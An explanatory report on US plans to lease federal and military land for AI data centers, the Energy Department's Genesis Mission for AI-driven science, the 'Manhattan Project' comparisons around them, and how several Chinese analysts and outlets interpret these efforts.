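# How China and other countries read AI data centers on US federal land: science program, commercial build-out or state AGI project

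## What is the United States building on federal land, and who calls it a Manhattan Project?

Since early 2025, the United States government has offered companies land belonging to its energy and defense departments for artificial intelligence (AI) data centers. In November 2025 it also launched the Genesis Mission, a program in which the Department of Energy applies AI to scientific research. The two efforts are separate and separately funded, but American officials describe both in terms of global rivalry and repeatedly compare them to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs and created several of the laboratories the Energy Department still runs.

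The construction on federal land is meant to provide AI compute, which means chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that powers them. Companies use compute for training, the long calculation that produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model. Some suspect that the construction is part of an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for AGI, and definitions range from rough parity with an educated person to superiority over every expert in every field. A data center looks much the same whether its tenant is pursuing AGI or serving chatbots to office workers, so the useful things to know about a site are who owns it, who pays for it and who decides what runs there.

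### The orders that opened the land

President Joe Biden started the effort to build AI data centers on federal land six days before he left office. In executive order 14141, the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), he directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to find at least three federal sites, if possible, that private companies could lease for "frontier AI data centers". The order defines these as data centers that can produce, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or beats the best of its day. Builders were to aim to start construction by January 2026 and be fully operating by the end of 2027.

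Companies would own what they built and pay all costs, including the agencies' environmental reviews and a market rent for the land. Biden also required applicants to submit a plan for the training they meant to do on the site. Operators had to match their electricity use with new clean power and sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute for joint research on their models and evaluation of the risks. Where procurement law allowed, they also had to commit to giving the government access to those models for national security work, at no worse than market rates. Biden summarized the plan more simply in the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), saying the two departments would lease sites where "the private sector can build frontier AI infrastructure at speed and scale".

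Donald Trump's order 14179 of January 23, 2025, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), revoked earlier AI policies and commissioned an action plan, according to the summary in the ETO AGORA database of AI laws, *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order did not open any federal land, but the Air Force cites it as one of the two orders behind its leases.

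Executive Order 14318 of July 23, 2025, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), now governs data centers on federal land. It revoked Biden's order and its conditions and replaced them with looser rules. The Interior and Energy Departments must consult industry and then offer authorizations for sites they identify. The Secretary of Defense may look for suitable land on military installations and lease it competitively, under an existing statute on military property, to support the department's "energy, workforce, and mission needs". A data center project qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work, about what tens of thousands of American homes draw, and a secretary can designate other projects.

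Executive Order 14318 does not require companies to disclose their training plans, submit their models for evaluation or sell them to the government. The order that Trump revoked gave the government a larger role in frontier models.

Trump did order the Commerce Department to launch a financial support initiative, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and commitments to buy a project's output. Under the order, federal aid below half of a project's cost is presumed not to amount to substantial federal control. That clause is meant to spare projects an environmental review, so it is weak evidence of who controls them. But it is consistent with the rest of the order, in which private sponsors lead and the government helps.

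### The sites and who would own them

The Energy Department moved before the armed services. In April 2025 it published a list of 16 of its sites that might suit data centers and asked developers for ideas. In July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The department chose them for practical reasons (space, power lines and room for new generating plants), but all four have nuclear histories, and a foreign analyst who looks them up will find links to the American bomb program. Oak Ridge enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, Paducah enriched it through the Cold War, and Savannah River made plutonium and tritium for warheads.

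Private developers are to build the data centers and power projects on Department of Energy land. *What is Super Intelligence?*, an explanatory web page from the department, confirms this division of labor and describes "announced plans to partner with private-sector developers." The passage gives no site, builder or opening date, and it reads like older text with new vocabulary added, so it is weak evidence about progress in late 2026.

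The Air Force followed on October 15, 2025, with a solicitation for long leases at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, Davis-Monthan in Arizona and Robins in Georgia. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, the data centers "will primarily support commercial use", and the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees that it will use them itself. Private lessees will own the buildings and pay for everything. The Air Force will receive cash or services of equivalent value and, where a developer brings its own power plant, priority access to that power when the grid fails. Officials prefer to move the base fence where they can, so that construction crews and operators don't have to pass through military security. Environmental review must come before any lease, and officials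 had not named any winners when they wrote the document.

The Army has gone further in choosing companies and in tying the data centers to its own needs. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), dated March 26, announced that it had conditionally selected two companies. Carlyle, an investment firm, was selected for about 1,384 acres (5.6 square kilometers) at Fort Bliss, Texas, and CyrusOne, a data center company jointly owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The Army is using enhanced use leases, which are long leases of underused military land that developers pay for in cash or services. Both companies must finance, build, operate, maintain and eventually dismantle their data centers, and the Army promises "no upfront cost to taxpayers".

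Task & Purpose's *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* reports that the Army's agreements give developers the land in exchange for access to computing power. Task & Purpose also found contracting documents for two more Army sites, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called the data centers "a critical resource" for keeping ahead of adversaries. The Army did not disclose how much of the capacity it would use, or for what.

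The March selection gave each company a period of exclusive lease negotiations. The Army aimed for a first operating capability at Fort Bliss in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, and at Dugway in fiscal 2029. No lease had been signed in March, so the Fort Bliss date was ambitious. An announced target is poor evidence that construction has since begun.

| Project | Builder and owner | Who pays | Intended users | Stage, with date |
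|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department land (Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah, Savannah River) | Private developers | Private developers, with federal aid possible | Mainly the developers' customers | Four sites chosen, July 2025 |
| Air Force land (five bases) | Private lessees | Lessees | Mainly commercial customers | Solicitation, October 2025 |
| Fort Bliss | Carlyle | Carlyle | Commercial customers, with Army access | Exclusive negotiations, March 2026 |
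| Dugway | CyrusOne | CyrusOne | Commercial customers, with Army access | Exclusive negotiations, March 2026 |

Neither service's announcement includes a company that trains frontier models. Carlyle is an investment firm and CyrusOne operates data centers. Either could rent its space to a leading AI developer or to another kind of customer, such as a bank.

The national laboratories' own supercomputers are separate from the data centers planned on leased federal land, although commentators often conflate them. The Energy Department has run such machines for decades, some for open science and some to simulate nuclear weapons, and it decides which projects get time on them, whereas tenants make that decision on leased land. The two are easy to confuse because Oak Ridge has both a laboratory with some of the world's fastest computers and land on offer to developers. The newest laboratory machines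 also come out of partnerships with industry. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a system at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which it planned with Nvidia and Oracle around 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with companies sharing the investment. A machine like that could train large models, but it is part of a government laboratory's program, which since late 2025 has meant the Genesis Mission.

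### What the Genesis Mission is

Trump created the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with executive order 14363, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He directed the Energy Secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform", a shared system that connects the laboratories' supercomputers and secure commercial cloud services with the federal government's scientific data. The department is to use the platform to train scientific foundation models, large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks within a field such as chemistry or plasma physics. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, would then propose hypotheses, run simulations and manage the work.

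The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the last piece, a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform" connected to robotic laboratories. In a search for a new alloy, for example, a model would suggest compositions, a simulation would rule out those unlikely to work, and a robotic laboratory would make and measure the rest. The measurements would go back into the model before the next round. The department says it aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

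The order's priority fields include advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science and semiconductors. The challenges the department later drew up also cover nuclear weapons work. The order does not mention AGI. It comes closest when it promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" and claims in its opening that America is in a race for global dominance in AI. A suspicious reader could cite those phrases as evidence of an AGI project, but they appear in the statement of purpose, and the tasks and deadlines that follow concern data, computers, laboratories and partnerships.

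Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the Mission and has complained about the emphasis on AI. In February 2026 he said that people forget "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. An early version of the program's website, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, carried the slogan "AI for discovery, not automation" and the logos of Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and other collaborators. Scientists on the platform get much of their general-purpose AI from the companies through a gateway, while the government concentrates on specialized models and the data.

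Trump gave the Energy Secretary 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on one or more of the Mission's scientific challenges. The Energy Department held a demonstration on July 22, the 240th day, at a summit in a Washington hotel. It was a pre-recorded video, and some of the audience felt let down after several delays and false starts, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The video showed a user choosing a commercial model, generating an access key and connecting to simulation agents and laboratory datasets. Oak Ridge staff were proudest of the single sign-on, which lets people from different institutions into one system and had been as difficult administratively as technically.

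Whether this met the test depends on how one reads the order. The department showed something in time, and the order only required it to "seek" to do so. But a recorded walk-through of a login and a toolkit falls short of a platform working on a named scientific problem. In February, FedScoop had described the coming release as a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version that is still useful.

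The research money is spread thinly across many projects. On the day of the demonstration, the department chose 278 projects involving 342 institutions, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. FedScoop put the total at $250 million, an average of about $900,000 per project. Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that a second round in October added $159 million for larger teams, along with $96 million for early-career researchers.

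By the Genesis Mission's first anniversary, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had committed another $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would cap funding for Genesis-related work in three of the department's offices at about $468 million. Congress had not passed a budget by late November, so a stopgap law due to expire on December 11 was funding the department at the previous year's level.

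"We are limited by funding," Gil told FedScoop, though he added that he did not like complaining about it. He has also had to rebut reports that his office takes money from other research to fund the Mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A year in, the Mission is a real national priority, but its director still has to ask Congress for money, as is common in Washington. In January 2026, Gil called it the administration's "flagship science and technology initiative", according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*.

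### Who said "Manhattan Project", and what they meant

People use "Manhattan Project" to refer to an effort's scale, its urgency, its secrecy, or the idea of a single decisive weapon that one country gets first. American speakers have mixed these meanings freely, and only one official body has explicitly applied the phrase to AGI.

That body is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress created in 2000 to study the security side of the US economic relationship with China. The top recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. To carry out the program, it proposed multiyear government contracts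 for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the goods those companies need.

By a "Manhattan Project," the Commission meant an urgent effort to reach AGI with a great deal of federal money. It proposed to do this through contracts, without a secret laboratory or nationalization. Its recommendations do not bind Congress or the president. Trump does not cite the Commission or its goal in the White House order on Genesis, issued a year later.

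Energy Secretary Chris Wright applied the comparison to the federal sites themselves. When his department published its list of 16 sites in April 2025, he called the global race for AI dominance the next Manhattan Project and promised that the United States would win it. The department repeated the slogan on social media in May. In July, announcing the four chosen sites, Wright described using department land for AI and energy as a way to speed up that project. These statements use the comparison most loosely. Wright seems to have meant urgency and the stakes of a contest, and he did not mention AGI or define winning. But he is also the cabinet member responsible for building America's nuclear warheads, and he was talking about places like Oak Ridge, a site of the original Manhattan Project, so a listener abroad could reasonably take him more literally than he intended.

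The Genesis order is worded more carefully. In it, Trump called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and recalled that the wartime program was a foundation of the Energy Department and its laboratories, but the goal of the new effort is science done with AI. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that Wright, speaking about the launch, was describing mobilization when he said the Mission would call on the country's best minds and industries much as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, compared the Mission only to Apollo, calling it the "largest marshaling of the federal government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo Project". McKenzie also noted that the order committed no funding.

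None of these speakers said the project was secret, and Gil has stressed that it is not. "It's not like we're going under a rock", he told a trade show audience in January, according to FedScoop, promising results as the work went along. In an essay in *Science* the day after the launch, he and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler argued that AI-assisted research needs data, methods and code that the public can inspect. But the platform is to operate under classification rules and federal cybersecurity standards, and the department must vet everyone who uses it, including foreign collaborators. A foreign government can therefore see the grants, the summits and the consortium of around 70 organizations, but not everything that runs on the machines.

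### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump added to the confusion by ordering federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, to the extent the law permits. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full text and gives the likely motive, which is that polls showed wide public unease about AI, with 73% of respondents opposed to a new data center in their own community. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* quotes Trump's explanation to reporters that "the other word is a fake word".

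Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability across the board. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* sets out the usual sequence, in which today's more specialized systems are followed by AGI and then superintelligence. The order instead uses "Super Intelligence" for exactly the technologies that the existing statute defines as artificial intelligence. The Department of Energy calls it "a broad technology area" and includes machine-based systems that can predict, recommend or decide, so a program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand qualifies.

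The order's date places the Genesis Mission's change in wording from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the weeks after September 29, ten months into the program. The Mission's work did not change. The program's early website carried the motto "A National Mission to Accelerate Science Through Artificial Intelligence", and the Department of Energy still wrote "AI" throughout its announcement of July 22, 2026. On its current Genesis page, the department says that the Mission unites laboratories, industry and universities "to harness Super Intelligence (SI)" for energy, science and national security. The explanatory page still uses both terms. Officials describe the "SI testbeds" they are building under the heading "AI testbeds", and elsewhere they still place the country in a "global AI race".

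Older documents keep their original wording because Trump exempted past orders, regulations and contracts. The original sentences on the newer pages were about machine learning for scientists and leases for developers. But someone who starts with the newer pages, perhaps in machine translation, will read that the department in charge of America's nuclear weapons is harnessing superintelligence for national security and planning "SI data centers" on its land.

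The definition may become narrower. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, 2026, to propose legislation with a new federal definition of Super Intelligence that reflects systems which do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". If Congress adopted such a definition, the label would then describe a level of capability, and the existing wording of the Genesis pages would imply a larger claim than it does now.

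## How do Chinese analysts read the Genesis Mission?

Chinese analysts have variously described the Genesis Mission as a national mobilization, a slogan, a sign that the American state has grown weak, and a system China should learn from. They largely agree with the Energy Department that it is a big program to speed up science with AI, and they disagree mostly about how well it will work. None of them presents it as a project to build AGI, and none argues that China has to stop it. They barely mention data centers on federal land.

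### Mobilization: the view from Fudan

Five researchers at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai take the Manhattan Project comparison most seriously. *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (Xin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls the Genesis order a "nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project", based on its policy intensity and organizational scale. The Chinese article came out on December 25, 2025, a month after Trump signed the order, and the center published an English abstract in January 2026.

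In their abstract, Xin and colleagues write that Washington is combining scientific data from across the federal agencies, computing power, talent and institutions into a single research system. They expect this to change both American research and the wider technological contest. The abstract does not mention AGI or weapons, and its comparison rests on scale and urgency, as Trump's did. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* (Hendrix, 2025) links the program to the White House's AI Action Plan of that summer, in which officials had already called scientific datasets a "national strategic asset". Xin and colleagues write of turning the same data into a "strategic force". Because much of the Fudan abstract's language echoes the White House's, it is weak evidence of Chinese alarm.

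One of the five, Wang Yibo, later wrote a harsher Chinese-language journal article with Cai Cuihong, the center's deputy director. In *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), Cai and Wang (2026) argue that Obama, Biden and Trump in his first term all treated AI as a technical tool that served American development. They say that in his second term Trump treats AI as a component of national power, a display of his personal power and an object of power in its own right. In their account, he builds that power at home out of compute, chips, energy, schooling and retraining, and abroad through exports, alliances and technical standards.

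Cai and Wang discuss Genesis in only a few sentences, in a passage about electricity. They say the program aims at scientific breakthroughs that would strengthen American leadership in science and technology. They add that it "is also seen as" a national-level mobilization and that it reflects Trump's plan to use AI to expand American power. For the mobilization label they cite the Fudan article that Wang helped write, so the two texts count as one reading of Genesis as a mobilization.

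Cai and Wang are unusual in discussing Executive Order 14318, which governs data centers on federal land. But they present it as a measure to simplify permits and encourage building on polluted industrial sites, and leave out the leases on military bases. They give more attention to Stargate, the private data center venture that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025 with a promised $500 billion of investment over four years. In their account, the companies put up the money, while the government offers easier land approvals, secure energy, diplomatic support and political protection. They conclude that the two sides invest together and share the risks and returns.

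That is the closest any of these analysts comes to describing a state-run build-out, and it goes too far. By Cai and Wang's own account, the companies supply the whole $500 billion. Tenants also pay for construction on the federal sites, so "joint investment" overstates what the government contributes as landlord. Cai and Wang have a better case when they point to the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents steer private industry for national defense. Trump invoked it in April 2026 to support the energy projects that AI needs.

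They do see a military purpose in American AI. Their examples include an Army contract with the weapons maker Anduril worth $20 billion over ten years, the use of Anthropic's Claude model in operations against Venezuela and in the Middle East, and a Pentagon agreement of May 1, 2026 that opened its most secret networks to seven companies. They argue that the government is drawing private firms into the machinery of state power, but none of these examples is part of Genesis. Cai and Wang also cite the Pentagon's decision in March 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected to the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They take this as proof that Trump puts power before safety, but it also shows that a leading AI developer could refuse the government's terms, which would have been hard for a laboratory in the Manhattan Project.

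They mention AGI once in their argument, as a risk that governments around the world now discuss. They advise Beijing to keep building its own technology, take a leading part in setting global rules and cooperate with developing countries.

### A slogan from another age: Li Yan

Li Yan runs the institute for science, technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank that foreign specialists generally identify as an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. His essay *America's Genesis Mission* (Li Yan, 2025) appeared on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website that carries Chinese and American commentary, sixteen days after Trump signed the order. Li accepts that the program is serious and that China is its target. He says chip embargoes and big technology companies' spending had not been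 enough to hold China off, and that applying AI to science was the missing piece. But he rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which he thinks is "little more than a political rallying point".

His main reason is that AI is a different kind of technology from the bomb. The Manhattan Project concentrated resources on a particular set of physical and engineering problems, in secret and in wartime, and it had a clear point of success. AI has no single breakthrough to aim at. It advances through repeated improvement of data, algorithms and computing power, and its benefits come from spreading through society. One country also can't keep the technology to itself, because people, money and methods cross borders. He points to DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models with openly available weights (the numbers produced by training that a user needs to run a model), as evidence that China could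 advance without the best chips. He argues that a government that tries to steer the whole course of discovery from a central platform has misunderstood how innovation spreads.

Li calls the contest a "protracted war", a phrase Chinese readers will know from Mao Zedong's 1938 lectures on outlasting Japan. Someone who sees the contest that way does not expect the United States to win decisively at a single moment, and so has little reason to fear that China must act before some date. Li doesn't draw that conclusion himself, but it follows from his argument.

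Li does not address an assumption common among researchers who worry about AGI, that AI systems will at some point do much of the work of improving AI and that whoever gets there first could then pull away. DeepSeek's success shows that a follower can get close under restrictions, but it does not rule out a leader breaking away. Cai Cuihong is more careful. In an interview that her center published in English, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she says that the gap is narrowing but notes that the developers of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, admit in their technical report that it trails the strongest closed American models.

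The Genesis Open Models Initiative also weakens Li's charge of central control. On August 7, 2026, the Energy Department announced that it would work with companies, laboratories and universities on a family of open-weight models for scientific research. DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026) reported the plan in Chinese within two days, under a headline that describes American AI-for-science strategy as entering its implementation stage. If the department publishes the weights as planned, laboratories in China will be able to download them. The builders of a decisive secret weapon would be unlikely to allow that, so the initiative supports Li's larger point.

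He then turns to practical obstacles, where a year of events has been kind to him:

- **Money.** Li saw a contradiction between big bets on AI and deep cuts to federal research, made worse by Trump's limited time in office. Congress has since balked at the Mission's budget, and Gil was still denying in November 2026 that it drains other research, as Clare Zhang reported.
- **Electricity.** AI is supposed to help solve energy problems, but training it takes a lot of power from an old grid. This obstacle bears harder on the commercial data centers than on Genesis, which depends heavily on machines the laboratories already have.
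- **Coordination.** Agencies, laboratories, universities and technology giants would all have to share data and intellectual property. Oak Ridge staff found even a common login hard to arrange, though they did arrange it.

Li also writes that Trump's order admits that American science lags behind China's. The order contains no such admission, and Li correctly says earlier in the same essay that it names no country. Rivalry with China may well be the order's motive, but Li is reading it into the text.

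### Zhang Zhipeng's tenant

Zhang Zhipeng thinks the order reveals a government in retreat. In *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, a December 2025 opinion piece in Hong Kong's English-language *South China Morning Post*, he argues that Washington used private contractors such as DuPont and Chrysler in the 1940s but took the land, hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents. Under Genesis, he says, it has gone from "sovereign owner" to "mere tenant", a customer in line for services it neither owns nor controls.

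Zhang cites the wording of the order as evidence. He says Section 3 requires the Energy Secretary to "secure access" to proprietary datasets and to "identify … resources available through industry partners". Section 5 calls for clear policies on who owns and may commercialize intellectual property. The phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears six times, which he takes to mean that Trump has given the department a job without the money to do it.

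Parts of Zhang's reading don't match the text of the order. Trump told the Energy Secretary to build a platform that would provide "secure access to appropriate datasets, including proprietary, federally curated, and open scientific datasets". "Secure" is an adjective there and concerns cybersecurity, but Zhang reads it as a verb, which makes the government seem to be begging for companies' data. The words he replaces with an ellipsis after "identify" refer to the federal government's own computing, storage and networking, including the laboratories' supercomputers. The intellectual property clause requires the department to settle who will own what the Mission produces, but doesn't itself transfer any rights.

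Zhang's conclusion about appropriations is sound, but his evidence for it is weak. Presidents routinely include language about appropriations in executive orders because only Congress can appropriate money, so counting the phrase proves little. Better support for his conclusion is that Congress then declined to provide much of what the White House asked for.

The leases support his underlying claim about capacity, since the Army has to bargain for a share of the computing power on its own bases. But "tenant" is an awkward metaphor for the sites on federal land, where the government is the landlord. Cai's description in the Guancha.cn interview fits this arrangement better than either Zhang's picture or the joint investment described in her own article. She says that government and Silicon Valley depend on each other: officials need the firms' models, chips, cloud services and engineers, and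 the firms need permits, energy, research funds, public contracts and export licenses, so each can frustrate the other.

If Zhang is even partly right, the United States lacks the control that a state AGI program would need. He is criticizing American decline, though, not suggesting that the technology is harmless. Beijing could worry as much about a company building AGI independently as about a government building it.

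### What China could copy

Two other groups of Chinese researchers study the American system to learn from it. Li Yaqi, a research assistant at the same Fudan center, wrote *Building Foundational Public Infrastructure for AI Compute, Research, and Data* (2025) six weeks before Trump launched Genesis, so it covers the Energy Department's national laboratories as they were before the mission. The paper describes a system in which supercomputers, research networks, shared scientific facilities, technical standards and demonstration projects reinforce one another, and recommends it as a "practical reference" for countries designing their own national AI capabilities.

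Li Yaqi mentions AGI in an opening sentence about a wave of scientific change "driven by artificial general intelligence". But that sentence describes the era, and Li then proposes shared compute, trusted data and safety tests that outsiders can audit. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, so the English may sound more dramatic than Li intended.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organization, produced the most detailed study. In February 2026 the Energy Department published 26 national challenges for Genesis to solve, and by March 20 a team at the Academy had posted a preprint about them on ChinaXiv, the Academy's preprint server. *Analysis of Key Issues and AI Solutions for the 26 Challenges* (Zhang Zhixiong, Zhang Na and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical need behind each challenge, the scientific difficulty, the specific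 problems to solve, where to concentrate effort, how AI might help and which AI techniques apply. It groups the results by field and ends with lessons for China's own national strategy on AI for science.

Chinese analysts admire the Genesis Mission's method. They think the Americans have turned broad strategic aims into a list of defined tasks and are using AI to reorganize how laboratories, computing centers and manufacturers work together. They emphasize materials research because it connects many of the fields. They say they aim to advance China's own program, and they treat Genesis as a long-term program that China can match.

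The Academy's team also describes the nuclear weapons work more clearly than the other analysts do. They list deterrence among the fields and describe plans to shorten the cycle between the agencies that design weapons and those that produce them. They mention digitizing decades of handwritten notes and analog drawings for use in simulations. They present all of this as one routine category among several and raise no alarm about it, perhaps because the laboratories' nuclear role has been public for eighty years.

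The English version is a machine translation and carries a notice advising readers to check the original, so it should be quoted with care. It uses two different names for the American program, gives the number of challenges as ten in some places and 26 in others, and sometimes adds text that reads like a grant application. One such passage describes a computing project as promising "a decisive strategic advantage in scientific sovereignty". The translation software probably added this line, since it appears beside boasts about "our core capability" in network hardware, which make no sense in an analysis of American policy. The line could be mistaken for an important finding because American theorists use almost the same phrase for the power to dominate all rivals.

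### The popular press and the harder line

Chinese news sites compare Genesis to the Manhattan Project as readily as American officials do. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), from the business and technology site Huxiu, calls it "the Manhattan of the AI age" in its headline. The article itself is calmer, and the writer explains that the program isn't about training a bigger chatbot and asks whether the United States can build the world's fastest machine for scientific discovery. The article also covers doubts about the program, including fears that dropping projects after short trials will hurt long-term basic research.

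The summary at the top of the article says that the Energy Department picked 278 projects with more than $5 billion in federal funding. According to the body of the article, that sum is the pledge to the whole Mission. It is about twenty times what the projects received. Someone who read only the summary would think the program is far larger than it is.

Specialists in China had better information. Wang Fang (2026) reported on the first awards for the newspaper *China Science Daily* in *美“创世纪计划”首批AI研究资助名单公布*, and a Chinese official who relied on this report would picture a crowded grant competition. Wang explained that every project but one would receive between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months. Teams that did well could then compete for $6 million to $15 million, and the director of Oak Ridge guessed that about one in ten would succeed. Wang also reported that the White House hadn't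 said where the $5 billion would come from or how long it would take to spend, and quoted an American physicist who feared that the grants would squeeze theorists and experimenters.

Harder-line writing in Chinese criticizes export controls, alliances and American hegemony. Six weeks before Genesis, Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025), of Tongji University in Shanghai, published *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, a journal article on the new phase of US-China rivalry in AI. They wrote that national security was at the center of Trump's AI policy and accused his administration of stripping ethics out of it. They still recommended managing the competition in basic research, working together on AI risk and preparing for crises.

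One Chinese report does link AGI, data centers and military strikes, but in it the US would be the attacker. In September 2026, Kankan News's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) denounced a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to Kankan, which belongs to Shanghai's state-owned broadcaster, the center's Jacob Stokes wanted the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to start working out what they would need to know to strike Chinese data centers that train or run AGI. Kankan overstated this as a proposal to carry out such strikes. Its expert, Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, attributed the idea to American anxiety.

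The report shows that the Chinese public has encountered the idea of bombing data centers to prevent AGI, and has encountered it as an American threat. This is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if it feared an American program, because governments have often condemned others for things they were prepared to do themselves.

### AGI, military purpose and the need to stop

The table sorts the main texts by how their authors treat AGI, military purpose and any need to stop the American effort.

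| Author | Institution and audience | Reading | AGI as the goal? | Military purpose? | Need to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues | Fudan; English abstract of a Chinese article | National mobilization for science | No | Not in the abstract | No |
| Cai and Wang | Fudan; Chinese scholars and officials | Expansion of American power | No; AGI appears only as a risk | Yes, in American AI generally | No; advise self-reliance and cooperation |
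| Li Yan | CICIR; mainly American readers | Serious program, false comparison | No | Only in the wartime project | No; expects a long contest |
| Zhang Zhipeng | *South China Morning Post*; international readers | The state as customer of the firms | No part of his case | Only in the wartime project | No; sees weakness |
| Zhang Zhixiong and colleagues | Chinese Academy of Sciences; Chinese researchers and planners | Model for AI in science | No | Yes, nuclear deterrence | No; draw lessons for China |
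| Li Yaqi | Fudan; English abstract | Laboratories as a model (before Genesis) | No; AGI describes the era | Not in the abstract | No |
| Huxiu | General Chinese readers | "Manhattan" headline, science program | No | Only in the comparison | No |

The last column is the weakest evidence in the table. A Chinese analyst who thought Beijing should sabotage American data centers would not publish the idea on a university website. That advice would go into the internal reports that Chinese think tanks write for officials alongside their public work. So these analysts' public silence about stopping Genesis is little evidence of what they privately believe.

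It is more revealing that few Chinese analysts describe AGI as the program's goal. Chinese writers discuss AGI openly, and an analyst who wanted more money for China's laboratories would have good reason to warn that Washington was building it. The scarcity of such warnings suggests that analysts don't see an AGI project in the Genesis documents. They may still see one elsewhere, such as at OpenAI or Anthropic, and consider Genesis less important.

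### What state ties and language do to the evidence

Most of these analysts work for institutions with close ties to the Chinese state. CICIR is linked to the intelligence service, so officials probably see its research, and the Academy of Sciences answers directly to the central government. The Fudan Development Institute, the university think tank that published the Chinese version of the mobilization article, lists advising the Communist Party and the state among its founding values. In its brochure, it names Wang Huning, now one of the party's most senior leaders, among the scholars who shaped it in the 1990s. Since 2023 it has also been an official research base for the Shanghai government.

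These ties give the analysts readers in government and limit what they can safely say in public, but they don't make an essay a statement of policy. If Beijing had an official position on the Manhattan Project comparison, a CICIR director would probably not have dismissed the comparison two weeks before Fudan researchers embraced it.

The analysts may believe everything they write, but they also have interests in how Genesis is seen. An analyst at the Academy who presents Genesis as well organized helps the case for a Chinese equivalent. Li Yan, writing for Americans, has reason to play down a program aimed at his country and to make American efforts at dominance look futile.

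The tone is also sharper in Chinese than in English, but AGI is no more prominent as an American goal, and the advice is still to compete and cooperate. In their English abstract, Xin and colleagues present the mobilization as a sign of American urgency and ambition. In the Chinese journal, Cai and Wang link the mobilization to the expansion of American power and contrast China's path with "technological hegemonism". The English pages are partly meant to impress foreign readers, since the Fudan Development Institute, a partner of the groups that publish them, counts public diplomacy and telling "China's story" well among its tasks. The two audiences overlap, however. China-US Focus also offers Li's page in Chinese, and Cai's center offers an English version of her interview with Guancha.cn, a nationalist news site for Chinese readers.

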